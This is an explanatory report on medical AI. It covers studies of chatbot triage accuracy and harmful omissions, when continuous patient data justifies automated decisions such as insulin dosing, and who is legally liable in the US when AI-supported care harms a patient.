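### How ChatGPT Health judged urgency

The ChatGPT Health study, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, mainly tested how well the product judged urgency. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Three physicians decided how soon each patient needed care, on a four-step scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played the symptoms down or up. This produced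 960 answers, collected over three days in January.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies. It also advised seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 answers (65%) about patients who could safely stay at home.

All 64 emergency answers concerned just two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. One answer described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences.

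In separate tests on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the failure rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which illnesses the researchers chose. More usefully, they found that the system did worst when a patient still seemed fairly well but was likely to deteriorate, which is when a frightened person most needs good advice about whether to wait.

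### The dispute over the test

The researchers required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. OpenAI objected that it had designed the product for continuing conversations in which people add details, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the basic version of all 60 cases to six other recent models. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough depended on the format:

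| Format | Scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter required | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, free answer | 50% |
| Patient-style wording, one letter required | 21% |

Many of the free-text answers told the patient to seek care that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, her blood sugar was high or she could not check it. The two AI judges, which had to assign each answer a lettered category, often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". The physician who checked a sample of the scoring did not agree that the asthma case clearly required the emergency department.

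These are good reasons not to treat 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and the asthma case without test results scored badly in every format. Conditional advice works only if the patient can carry it out. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician judged one model's hedged answer to that asthma case inappropriate because the patient needed a definite, urgent recommendation. Researchers would have to let ChatGPT Health ask its questions and give it prepared answers to settle the matter.

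### Newer chatbots

The psychiatric study tested 15 chatbots, most of them released between March 2025 and March 2026. The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time advising care within 24 to 48 hours. But 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency, and they correctly judged only about a fifth of the cases that needed attention within a week. Like the cautious sorter in the table, they caught most emergencies by sending on many people who could have waited.

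Newer models were not reliably better at recognising emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four product families. The newer model recognised more emergencies in two families, the same number in one and fewer in the other.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested answers to questions about breathing problems and found large differences between products. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 out of 50 answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The exact rates are uncertain with samples this small, but even 4 in 50 is a lot if the patient has no other source of advice. In the psychiatric test, everything relevant was also in a single message, whereas people in the Oxford study often left out important symptoms.

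### Nurses and doctors misjudge urgency too

Defenders of AI sorting can fairly reply that human triage is also far from perfect. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as a physician for 53.1% of children, while ChatGPT-4o matched the physician for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. When clinicians independently rated the written psychiatric cases, pairs of them agreed only 63.1% of the time on average.

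A clinic that rejected every person or tool that makes errors in sorting patients would have to reject its nurses too. The nurses' 53.1% accuracy is the share of cases in which they matched the physician's judgment, which is treated as correct. Rating a patient as more urgent than the physician did also counts as an error, so the figure doesn't mean that the nurses missed nearly half of the emergencies.

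Nurses also have a chance to correct their mistakes, because a child whose urgency they underestimate is still in the waiting room, where someone may notice that she is getting worse. If a chatbot advises someone to wait until tomorrow, that person is at home, away from clinical staff. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence in San Francisco, believes that clinicians still have an advantage in real-world triage (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). A trial could test this by comparing how many patients are harmed after human and AI triage.

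### What the answer leaves out

Even when a case reaches a doctor, the AI's advice may be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured this with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated how much harm would result from taking each action wrongly or failing to take it when needed.

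The current version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. The comparison includes older models as well as recent ones such as GPT-5.5, so the top of the range is a poor guide to current products. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) gives 22.2%, a figure from an earlier version of the study.

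Omissions, such as a necessary test the AI never suggested, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wrong statements are easier to catch because the doctor has something specific to question. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving a woman with advanced skin cancer her next infusion, with precautions, even though she had reacted severely to an earlier one.

Suppose a man taking the blood thinner apixaban complains of tiredness, and the AI suggests a thyroid test, better sleep and a follow-up visit. Each suggestion is reasonable, so a doctor who checks them one by one will approve them all. But the AI has left out a blood count, which could reveal that he is slowly bleeding. To notice the omission, the doctor has to think of the possible causes herself, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save. A confidence threshold wouldn't catch the omission either, because the model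 gives no confidence figure for a test it didn't suggest.

The severe-harm figures probably overstate the danger to real patients. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the AI had only implied it, and many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. Wu and colleagues say the rates are indicators for their chosen cases and do not measure how often harm occurs in practice.

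They also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for these cases. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations from the AI. If they had included all of these recommendations, their plans would have been better than both the ones they wrote and the AI's, evidently because the physicians and the AI had missed different things.

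AI models can differ in what they leave out. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4, and on one scenario GPT-5.2 scored 4 while five other models scored 1 or 2. A clinic could therefore ask a second model what the first one left out. Wu and colleagues found that having a model review answers from another company's model worked somewhat better than having it review its own, though the strength of the final reviewer mattered more.

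A fixed list of what an answer must contain can also help here. For a tired patient on a blood thinner, the software could require a recent blood count before finalising any plan. The clinic could add an item to the list whenever it discovered a missed diagnosis.

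## Does richer data about the patient justify relying more on AI?

A rule that requires a recent blood count works only if the software can get the result. The software that doses the 74-year-old's warfarin is also limited by the data it can get. If it could read her pharmacy records, it would find the antibiotic she started yesterday even if nobody asked about new medicines. With her full medical history and a stream of readings from a watch, it could use more facts than any doctor has time to read.

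More data about a patient does not necessarily justify giving AI more authority. It can improve the estimate of what is wrong with the patient or reveal a wrong decision sooner, but it can also set off more false alarms, which create work for clinicians. Even a better estimate is useless if it would not change what anyone does.

### When a better estimate changes the treatment

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

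p·B > (1−p)·H

Adding p·H to both sides gives p·(H+B) > H, so the doctor should treat when

p > H/(H+B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, express the same threshold as 1/(1+B/H). They note that clinicians have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors follow.

Suppose the benefit is worth $9,000 and the harm $1,000, which puts the threshold at 10%. A clinic then offers patients a month of monitoring with a wearable sensor. The readings look worrying in 64% of people who have the disease and in 7% of those who do not. The monitoring is equally accurate for everyone, but it is useful only to some of them:

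| Probability before monitoring | If the readings are worrying | If they are reassuring | Best decision | Value of the data per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.2% | Do not treat, whatever the readings | $0 |
| 5% | 32% | 2% | Treat only if the readings are worrying | about $220 |
| 40% | 86% | 21% | Treat, whatever the readings | $0 |

The data is useful only if it can move a patient across the 10% line, which in this example is possible only for patients who start between about 1.2% and 22%. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used this reasoning in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* to work out when a test is worth doing. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the range and treat without testing above it. The range shrinks if the test is risky or expensive.

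A National Academies Press book gives the example of a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would skip the test because they would treat the patient either way.

An AI system can therefore become much better informed about a patient without making a better decision. The patient in the bottom row gets the same treatment despite the large gain in knowledge from 40% to 86%. In the warfarin case, however, one line in a pharmacy record changes the right decision from raising the dose to leaving it alone. Before a clinic gives software more authority because it has more data, someone should check how often the extra data changes a decision and whether the new decisions are better.

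### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Diabetes offers the best evidence that continuous data can justify letting software act alone. In automated insulin delivery, a patient wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and an algorithm connects them:

1. The sensor measures glucose under the skin every few minutes.
2. The algorithm forecasts where the glucose level is heading.
3. If the forecast is too high or too low, the algorithm changes the flow of insulin.
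4. The pump delivers the new amount, and the next readings show its effect.

A clinician first helps the patient set the background rate of insulin and the doses for meals and corrections, and the algorithm works from those settings. In most systems, the patient still enters meals into the pump. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) tested a system without this step in 26 adults. Nobody approves the individual doses in either kind of system.

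These pumps were already available for type 1 diabetes when Kudva and colleagues published a large trial in type 2 in 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they randomly assigned 319 adults who used insulin to either an automated system or their usual method, and gave everyone a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, HbA1c, the measure of average blood sugar, had fallen by 0.9 percentage points in the automated group and 0.3 in the other, according to JoVE's *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*. Blood sugar was in the target range 64% of the time in the automated group and 52% in the other, a difference of nearly three hours a day.

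Since both groups had sensors, the data alone does not explain the gain. However, 96% of the participants had been injecting insulin, so the automated group got a pump as well as an algorithm, and some of the improvement may have come from the pump. *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises an earlier trial in type 1 diabetes that avoids this problem, because all 168 participants had both a sensor and a pump. Over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the group whose pumps adjusted automatically and stayed at 59% in the other group.

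The automated system was reasonably safe in type 2 diabetes. The American College of Physicians (2025) reports that patients kept it in automatic mode 93% of the time and had no more episodes of low blood sugar than the comparison group. One patient in the automated group had a severe episode, which resolved after the patient ate carbohydrate (HCPLive, 2025). But the trial was industry-sponsored and lasted 13 weeks, which is too short to show whether patients avoid complications such as blindness or kidney failure. In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) combined ten trials and found a larger gain of about 22 percentage points in time in the target blood sugar range, although the trials averaged fewer than 80 people each.

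The pump's algorithm does not need to forecast perfectly, because new readings arrive within minutes and it can adjust later doses. A warfarin clinic has to wait days to see the effect of a dose. But the pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered, which keeps lowering blood sugar for hours. It can only stop adding more, and the patient may have to eat something. So the system needs limits on dose size as well as frequent readings.

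The pump and the display also rely on the same sensor, so one fault affects both. If the sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin, and the display still shows a normal glucose level. The patient needs an independent check, such as a finger-prick test when she feels shaky but the display looks normal.

### How UpDoc limits its own doses

UpDoc, the insulin app that the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, has less data than a pump and changes doses more slowly. The patient reports by voice or text her blood sugar, meals, symptoms and the doses she has taken, and the app can also receive readings from a connected meter or sensor. It then tells her how much insulin to take.

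A clinician has already chosen the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range and the rule for adjusting the dose. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The same inputs therefore give the same dose. The language model could still do harm by misrecording a reading, for example by writing down 150 when the patient says "one fifteen".

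Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, UpDoc can change a dose by at most 20% at a time. It can raise the dose every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, and lower it daily. If it lowers the dose repeatedly, a clinician has to review the case. The 20% limit protects better against a single mistake than against a series of them. Three 20% increases in a row would take a 20-unit dose to almost 35 units, so the maximum dose set by the clinician is an important second limit.

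UpDoc is also cautious about dangers that nobody listed in advance. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not mention, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention. This will send some people to a doctor for harmless complaints, but it avoids having a language model decide which new symptoms matter.

The FDA cleared UpDoc without any clinical testing of the app. It accepted software tests and studies of whether people could use the app safely, because UpDoc closely resembled an insulin calculator already on the market. Some separate evidence suggests that the approach works. DHInsights cites a clinical trial published in 2023, shortly before the company was founded, in which the technology helped patients reach the right insulin dose sooner and control their blood sugar better than standard care did.

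According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company may also make certain changes without a new application, including to the default target range, the highest dose a clinician can configure and the definitions of symptoms, as long as it leaves the core dosing logic alone and the software passes every test. These conditions are a sensible answer to the worry that a company could replace an approved model overnight, although a new definition of a "low blood sugar symptom" could affect patients as much as a new formula.

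### Why most alerts can be false

A consumer watch's alerts are much less reliable because it mostly monitors healthy people, whereas insulin software monitors people known to have diabetes.

Suppose a watch has 90% sensitivity for a heart condition, so that it alerts 90% of the wearers who have it. Its specificity is 98%, so it stays silent for 98% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 wearers:

| | 0.5% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
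|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 50 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 45 | 900 |
| False alerts | 199 | 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 18% | 83% |

If the condition is rare, more than four in five alerts are false, even though the watch is right about 98% of healthy people.

Frequent checks make this worse. If the watch ran a new test every day with the same 2% rate of false alarms, and the errors were independent, about 45% of healthy wearers would get at least one false alert within a month (1−0.98^30). Errors tend to recur in the same people, so the actual share would be lower, but developers still have to make each check much stricter than a one-off test, for example by requiring several abnormal readings in a row. In the Apple Heart Study, only 0.52% of 419,297 participants received an irregular-rhythm alert over 117 days, according to MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes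 Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019).

Strict rules make it easier to miss short episodes of atrial fibrillation. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial of two smartwatches in people who had recently had a stroke. The watches could detect atrial fibrillation, but how well they did so depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch.

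Watches do better when doctors give them to people at high risk. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports on EQUAL, a Dutch trial that randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care. Researchers found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the standard-care group. *Apple Watch beats standard care*, an article in the online retailer Galaxus's magazine, reports that the watches flagged possible atrial fibrillation in 72 people, of whom 21 had it. That is a positive predictive value of 29%, so most alerts were false even in this high-risk group. A team of people reviewed the heart tracings within 24 hours, which kept the false alerts from being diagnosed as atrial fibrillation.

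Missed cases are the bigger problem with Apple's alert for high blood pressure, which the FDA cleared in September 2025. Its sensitivity is 41.2% and its specificity 92.3%, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. An alert multiplies the odds that the wearer has high blood pressure by 5.35, and the absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.64. Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania estimated what this would mean for Americans who did not know they had the condition. University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* gives their results by age:

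| Age | Chance of high blood pressure before using the watch | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A 65-year-old whose watch gives no alert still has about a one in three chance of high blood pressure. Measuring it with a cuff costs almost nothing and does no harm, so it would be worth doing even if her chance were much lower. But she may take the lack of an alert as reassurance and skip the measurement.

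### More atrial fibrillation, but no clear fall in strokes

Even if every alert is correct, more data may not help the patient, as the Danish LOOP trial showed. In *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021) studied 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had a risk factor for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants a small heart monitor, implanted under the skin, that recorded continuously for about three years. A physician reviewed the recordings daily, and the team recommended an anticoagulant to anyone with an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting at least six minutes.

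| Over about five years | Monitored | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started an anticoagulant | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |

For every 1,000 people monitored, doctors diagnosed about 196 more cases of atrial fibrillation and put about 165 more people on anticoagulants. There were about 11 fewer strokes or other clots and 9 more major bleeds, but either difference could be due to chance.

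Monitoring may still be useful despite LOOP's result. Svendsen and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 35% reduction in strokes, and the 20% reduction they observed would be worth having if real. The two groups also began to diverge only after two or three years. However, a later analysis, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, found no significant reduction in disabling or fatal strokes. STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial that used two weeks of hand-held recordings, had a different result from LOOP, as Svennberg and Braunschweig (2021) discuss in *Screening for atrial fibrillation*.

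A likely explanation is that continuous monitoring finds a milder form of the condition. Before such monitors existed, doctors mostly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in people who had symptoms or whose episodes lasted long enough to appear on a brief tracing. Most episodes in LOOP were short, according to *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*. That review also warns against concluding that anticoagulants fail in everyone with short episodes, because LOOP was not designed to test this.

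The treatment threshold helps to explain the result. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that when a treatment is meant to prevent an event, the doctor should look at the risk of that event and not at the probability of a diagnosis. Let M be the yearly risk of stroke without treatment, r the share of strokes that an anticoagulant prevents, and k the yearly risk of a serious bleed that it adds. If a serious bleed is as bad as a stroke, treatment is worthwhile when r·M > k, or

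M > k/r

With invented values of 1% for k and 60% for r, the threshold is a stroke risk of about 1.7% a year. Of two patients with the same diagnosis, one who has several hours of atrial fibrillation a day may be well above the threshold, and one whose only episode lasted ten minutes may be below it.

An AI model learns from past patients. If most of them had long episodes of atrial fibrillation, the model will overestimate how much an anticoagulant would help someone whose watch recorded a ten-minute episode. The data about that person would be excellent, but the model would be applying evidence from people unlike her.

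### Finding one line in a long record

Medical records present the opposite difficulty, since they may contain an important fact that no one has read. FOX 13 reports one such case, described by Jim Hotaling, a surgeon at University of Utah Health. An AI tool searched a young patient's long record and flagged that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling asked the patient, who confirmed it. Doctors then evaluated and treated him for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem.

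The AI was useful here because its finding was easy to check. It pointed to a specific fact, and if that fact had been wrong, Hotaling would have lost only a few minutes of conversation. He did not have to rely on the software to decide on treatment.

But one success does not show how often such tools miss something. MIRA's simulated cases do not show this either, because they tested diagnosis rather than finding a single fact in a long record. A more relevant test would place known facts in long records, then count how many of them the AI finds and how many other facts it invents.

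Chatbots have more trouble judging a large amount of data as a whole. In January 2026, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler connected ChatGPT Health to ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart health. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of his column, reports that the chatbot gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and considered his risk of a heart attack very low. After Fowler added his medical records, the grade rose to a D.

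He then repeated the question several times, and the grade varied between an F and a B. Repeating the question changed the grade more than adding his medical records had, so the new data may not have caused the improvement to a D. The chatbot also failed to retain his age and sex, and sometimes left his recent blood tests out of its analysis. Anthropic's Claude gave more consistent grades, from C to B-minus. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings and was working on more stable answers.

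One man's experience with an early release is weak evidence about current products, but his method is good. A patient can ask a chatbot the same question in several new conversations before she takes the answer seriously. Consistent answers may still be wrong, but if the answers disagree, she should not rely on any of them.

Fowler's data also had faults that more data would not have fixed. His resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, probably because the sensors differed, and ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his health. ChatGPT also relied on the watch's estimate of his fitness, although independent researchers have found that such estimates are 13% too low on average.

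Taking more readings reduces random error but not systematic error. If each heart rate reading is off by about 10 beats a minute at random, the average of 100 readings will be off by only about 1 (10/√100). But if a new watch reads 5 beats too high, a million readings from it will still average 5 beats too high. The cardiologist Eric Topol told Fowler that analysing such data properly requires a dedicated model that accounts for these weaknesses and links the readings to people's later health.

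### Errors, gaps and people without devices

Linking records can spread mistakes as well as facts. If a clerk enters a penicillin allergy in the wrong chart, every system connected to that chart may advise against the best antibiotic for that patient for years. Hotaling guarded against such mistakes by asking the patient about his family before acting.

A record can also be accurate and still mislead. The 74-year-old's pharmacy record would show that she collected an antibiotic, but not that she missed two warfarin tablets last week. Both facts matter, so software with access to the record would still have to ask her about missed doses.

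Gaps in the data are especially misleading because they can look like good health. A watch left on a bedside table records no irregular heartbeats. A patient with few test results may be healthy or may be unable to afford a doctor, and a model that treats these cases alike will underestimate the risk for the patient who can't afford care. Software should therefore report how much data it had, for example "no irregular rhythm in 40 hours of wear this month".

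Many patients do not have the devices. An estimated 30 million Americans use an Apple Watch, so most adults do not, and in EQUAL the researchers had to supply the watches. Automated insulin systems are expensive, and in 2025 the Harvard physician Sarah Post wrote that American insurers did not yet cover them for type 2 diabetes.

This creates a dilemma for a clinic that wants to give AI more authority when the data is better. If the software may act alone only for patients with continuous readings, the others will keep waiting for a doctor, but if it may act alone for everyone, patients without devices will get automated decisions based on poor data. A clinic could lend devices to patients whose treatment might change because of the readings, without spending money on those whose treatment would stay the same.

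The same test helps with privacy. Fowler points out that the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover ChatGPT because it is not a healthcare provider. OpenAI promises to encrypt the data and not to train its models on it, but he calls this "essentially a pinkie promise". A patient who wants help with a swollen knee has little reason to upload ten years of heart readings and therapy notes, which are unlikely to change the advice. Relatives have an interest too, because the record that may have saved Hotaling's patient contained the causes of three other people's deaths, and families usually get no say in who analyses such details.

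### Which decisions to hand over

Richer data makes the strongest case for automation when a decision recurs often, its effects show up quickly in the data, and a clinician can set safe limits in advance. Insulin dosing meets these conditions, and randomised trials support automating it. Warfarin dosing comes closer to meeting them when patients test their INR at home every week, because the software could detect a wrong dose sooner. A clinic might let the software make small dose changes for those patients, while a nurse still approves changes for patients who test once a month.

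Software can also arrange cheap, harmless tests without a doctor's approval. If an alert suggests high blood pressure, H is the burden of an unnecessary cuff measurement, so even a small chance that the alert is correct justifies taking one. By the same reasoning, an AI system can search every record for family histories like the one Hotaling's tool found, as long as someone confirms the facts with the patient before treating her.

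The clinician and the patient should decide whether to start an anticoagulant after a watch records a ten-minute episode. After the LOOP trial, it is uncertain whether the treatment would do more good than harm. They also get no quick feedback on the decision, because a patient who takes the drug and has no stroke cannot tell whether she would have had one without it.

More data may make the AI's output harder for the clinician to check, though. She can confirm a family history with one question, but she cannot look through the 6 million heartbeats behind a risk score. Her approval of such a score adds little unless she has independent evidence for it, such as a trial in which patients treated according to the score did better. Without that evidence, she would do better to ignore the score and decide from the facts she can confirm.

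Even a perfect risk estimate would not settle what the patient should do. Suppose her stroke risk is exactly 2% a year. If she thinks a serious bleed is as bad as a stroke, the anticoagulant is worth taking above a stroke risk of 1.7%, so she should take it. If she thinks a bleed is twice as bad, that threshold rises to 3.3% and she should decline. Ten more years of heart data would not show how she weighs the two, so someone has to ask her.

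## Who should pay when an AI-supported decision harms a patient?

Suppose nobody asks the 74-year-old about new medicines. The software recommends raising her warfarin dose by 10%, and her clinician accepts. Ten days later she bleeds into her brain, loses the use of her right arm and now needs paid help at home. In the United States, she could seek compensation from the clinician, the hospital that runs the clinic or the company that developed the software, but she would have to prove something different against each.

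### Suing the clinician

In a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. The duty is obvious here. To show that the clinician fell below the standard, the patient needs an expert witness, normally a clinician in the same field, to testify that competent clinicians ask about new medicines before raising a dose.

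Causation is harder, because the antibiotic would have strengthened the warfarin's effect even at the old dose. Suppose her risk of a serious bleed over those weeks was:

- 6% as things happened
- 5% if the clinician had left the dose alone but still not known about the antibiotic
- 2% if the clinician had asked, learned of the antibiotic and arranged an early INR test

The court must decide whether the clinician's mistake more likely than not caused the bleed. If the mistake was raising the dose, the probability that it did is (6−5)/6, or 17%, and the patient loses. She wins if the mistake was failing to ask about new medicines, because the probability is then (6−2)/6, or 67%. These figures are invented, but a difference like this is why her lawyer should build the case around the missing question rather than the 10% dose increase.

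### Suing the hospital

A hospital has to pay for the negligence of its employees, so if the clinician is an employee, the same evidence may win the patient's claims against both the clinician and the hospital. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. To hold the hospital liable for a contractor's negligence, the patient would usually have to show that the hospital led her to believe the doctor was on its staff.

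She could also claim that the hospital was careless, for example because it never tested the software or gave one clinician forty proposals and no time to read them. She would need evidence of what a careful hospital would have done. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in JAMA, lists steps such as asking the vendor for data on bias, testing the tool on local patients and adding AI incidents to the hospital's existing safety reports. These recommendations are voluntary, but an expert witness could cite them.

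Testing is expensive, though. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen points out that some hospitals can afford to evaluate and monitor AI and others cannot. If courts expected every hospital to do what the richest ones do, a small rural hospital might have to go without useful software or risk a lawsuit it could not defend.

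California's legislature has decided to hold hospitals and clinics accountable for clinical AI alongside developers, according to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026).

### Suing the developer

The patient could sue the developer for negligence or bring a product liability claim. For a product liability claim, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the developer was careless.

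Every copy of a program is the same, so she would normally have to show a defect in its design or its warnings. In many states, she would prove a design defect by describing a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury. That is easy here, because the developer could have made the software prompt the user for new medicines before it calculated any dose. It would be much harder if the fault lay inside a machine-learning model. According to a legal analysis quoted by ACSH, an American science advocacy group, patients struggle to identify a specific design defect when they cannot see how a device works.

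A claim about warnings would probably fail. The maker of a medical product usually has to warn the doctor, not the patient, and doctors already know that some antibiotics interact with warfarin.

The developer may also argue that its software is not a product. American courts have often accepted this for software that advises a clinician, reasoning that the clinician makes the decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

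Another obstacle is that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has gone through the FDA's full approval process. Most AI devices, including UpDoc, reached the market by closely resembling an existing product, so their makers generally do not get this protection.

Even if the developer loses in court, it may not bear the cost, because it can require the hospital to sign an indemnification clause, which obliges the hospital to reimburse the developer for any damages. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants to restrict such clauses.

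The patient may never get to trial. She is retired and has lost no wages, so her award might be fairly small, while her lawyer, who is paid only if she wins, may have to hire experts on anticoagulants, hospital management and software. Even if she wins, she may not collect the full award. Suppose a jury puts 20% of the blame on the clinician, 30% on the hospital and 50% on a developer that has since gone bankrupt. In some states, she could collect the whole award from the hospital, but many states have limited that rule, and there she could lose the developer's half.

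### Why it is safest to use AI to confirm usual care

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined the doctor's position in JAMA in 2019. They considered eight scenarios, in which an AI system recommends either the usual treatment or an unusual one, the recommendation is right or wrong, and the doctor follows or rejects it:

| The AI's recommendation | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
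|---|---|---|
| Usual care, and right for this patient | No injury | Injury, and the doctor is probably liable |
| Usual care, but wrong for this patient | Injury, but the doctor is probably not liable | No injury |
| Unusual care, and right for this patient | No injury | Injury, but the doctor is probably not liable |
| Unusual care, but wrong for this patient | Injury, and the doctor is probably liable | No injury |

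The doctor is probably liable in only two of the eight scenarios, and in both she departed from usual care and the patient was harmed as a result. Her liability doesn't depend on what the AI recommended. Price and colleagues concluded that the law makes it safest for doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

Liability can discourage doctors from following AI advice that would help patients. Suppose a system recommends unusual treatments and is right about them 90% of the time. A doctor who always follows it injures 10% of these patients and is probably liable for each injury, while a doctor who always rejects it injures 90% and is probably never liable.

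The warfarin case belongs in the bottom row. A 10% dose increase is usual care for an INR of 1.7, but not for a patient who has just started an interacting antibiotic. The clinician would gain little by pointing out that the software recommended the increase.

The table will change if using AI becomes part of the standard of care. An expert quoted by Medical Economics (2025) expects this to happen gradually, starting in certain subspecialties. Until then, a doctor who rejects correct but unusual advice can usually defend herself by showing that many competent colleagues would have done the same. Price and colleagues advised doctors to ask their malpractice insurers how they cover the use of AI. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they also urged doctors to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much to trust it.

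### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Jurors may not see these cases the way Price and colleagues did. In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that an AI tool had also missed it, and others that the tool had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows how many sided with the patient:

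| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the increase of 15 to 23 percentage points in the share who blamed her was due only to the AI's output.

In this experiment, participants saw only a case in which the alert was right. They did not see the false alarms that a radiologist correctly dismisses, because nobody sues over those. Some participants also learned that half of the tool's alerts were false. That brought the figure for the brain bleed back to about 50%, but it made less difference for the cancer. Defence lawyers should therefore tell the jury how often the tool is wrong, so hospitals need to measure this.

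In an earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues on treatment decisions, about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and whose patient was then injured. Participants were fairly lenient towards doctors who gave usual care and towards those who followed the AI's advice to depart from it. A doctor worried about jurors might therefore conclude that agreeing with the AI is the safest choice, which is close to the opposite of what Price and colleagues found in the law.

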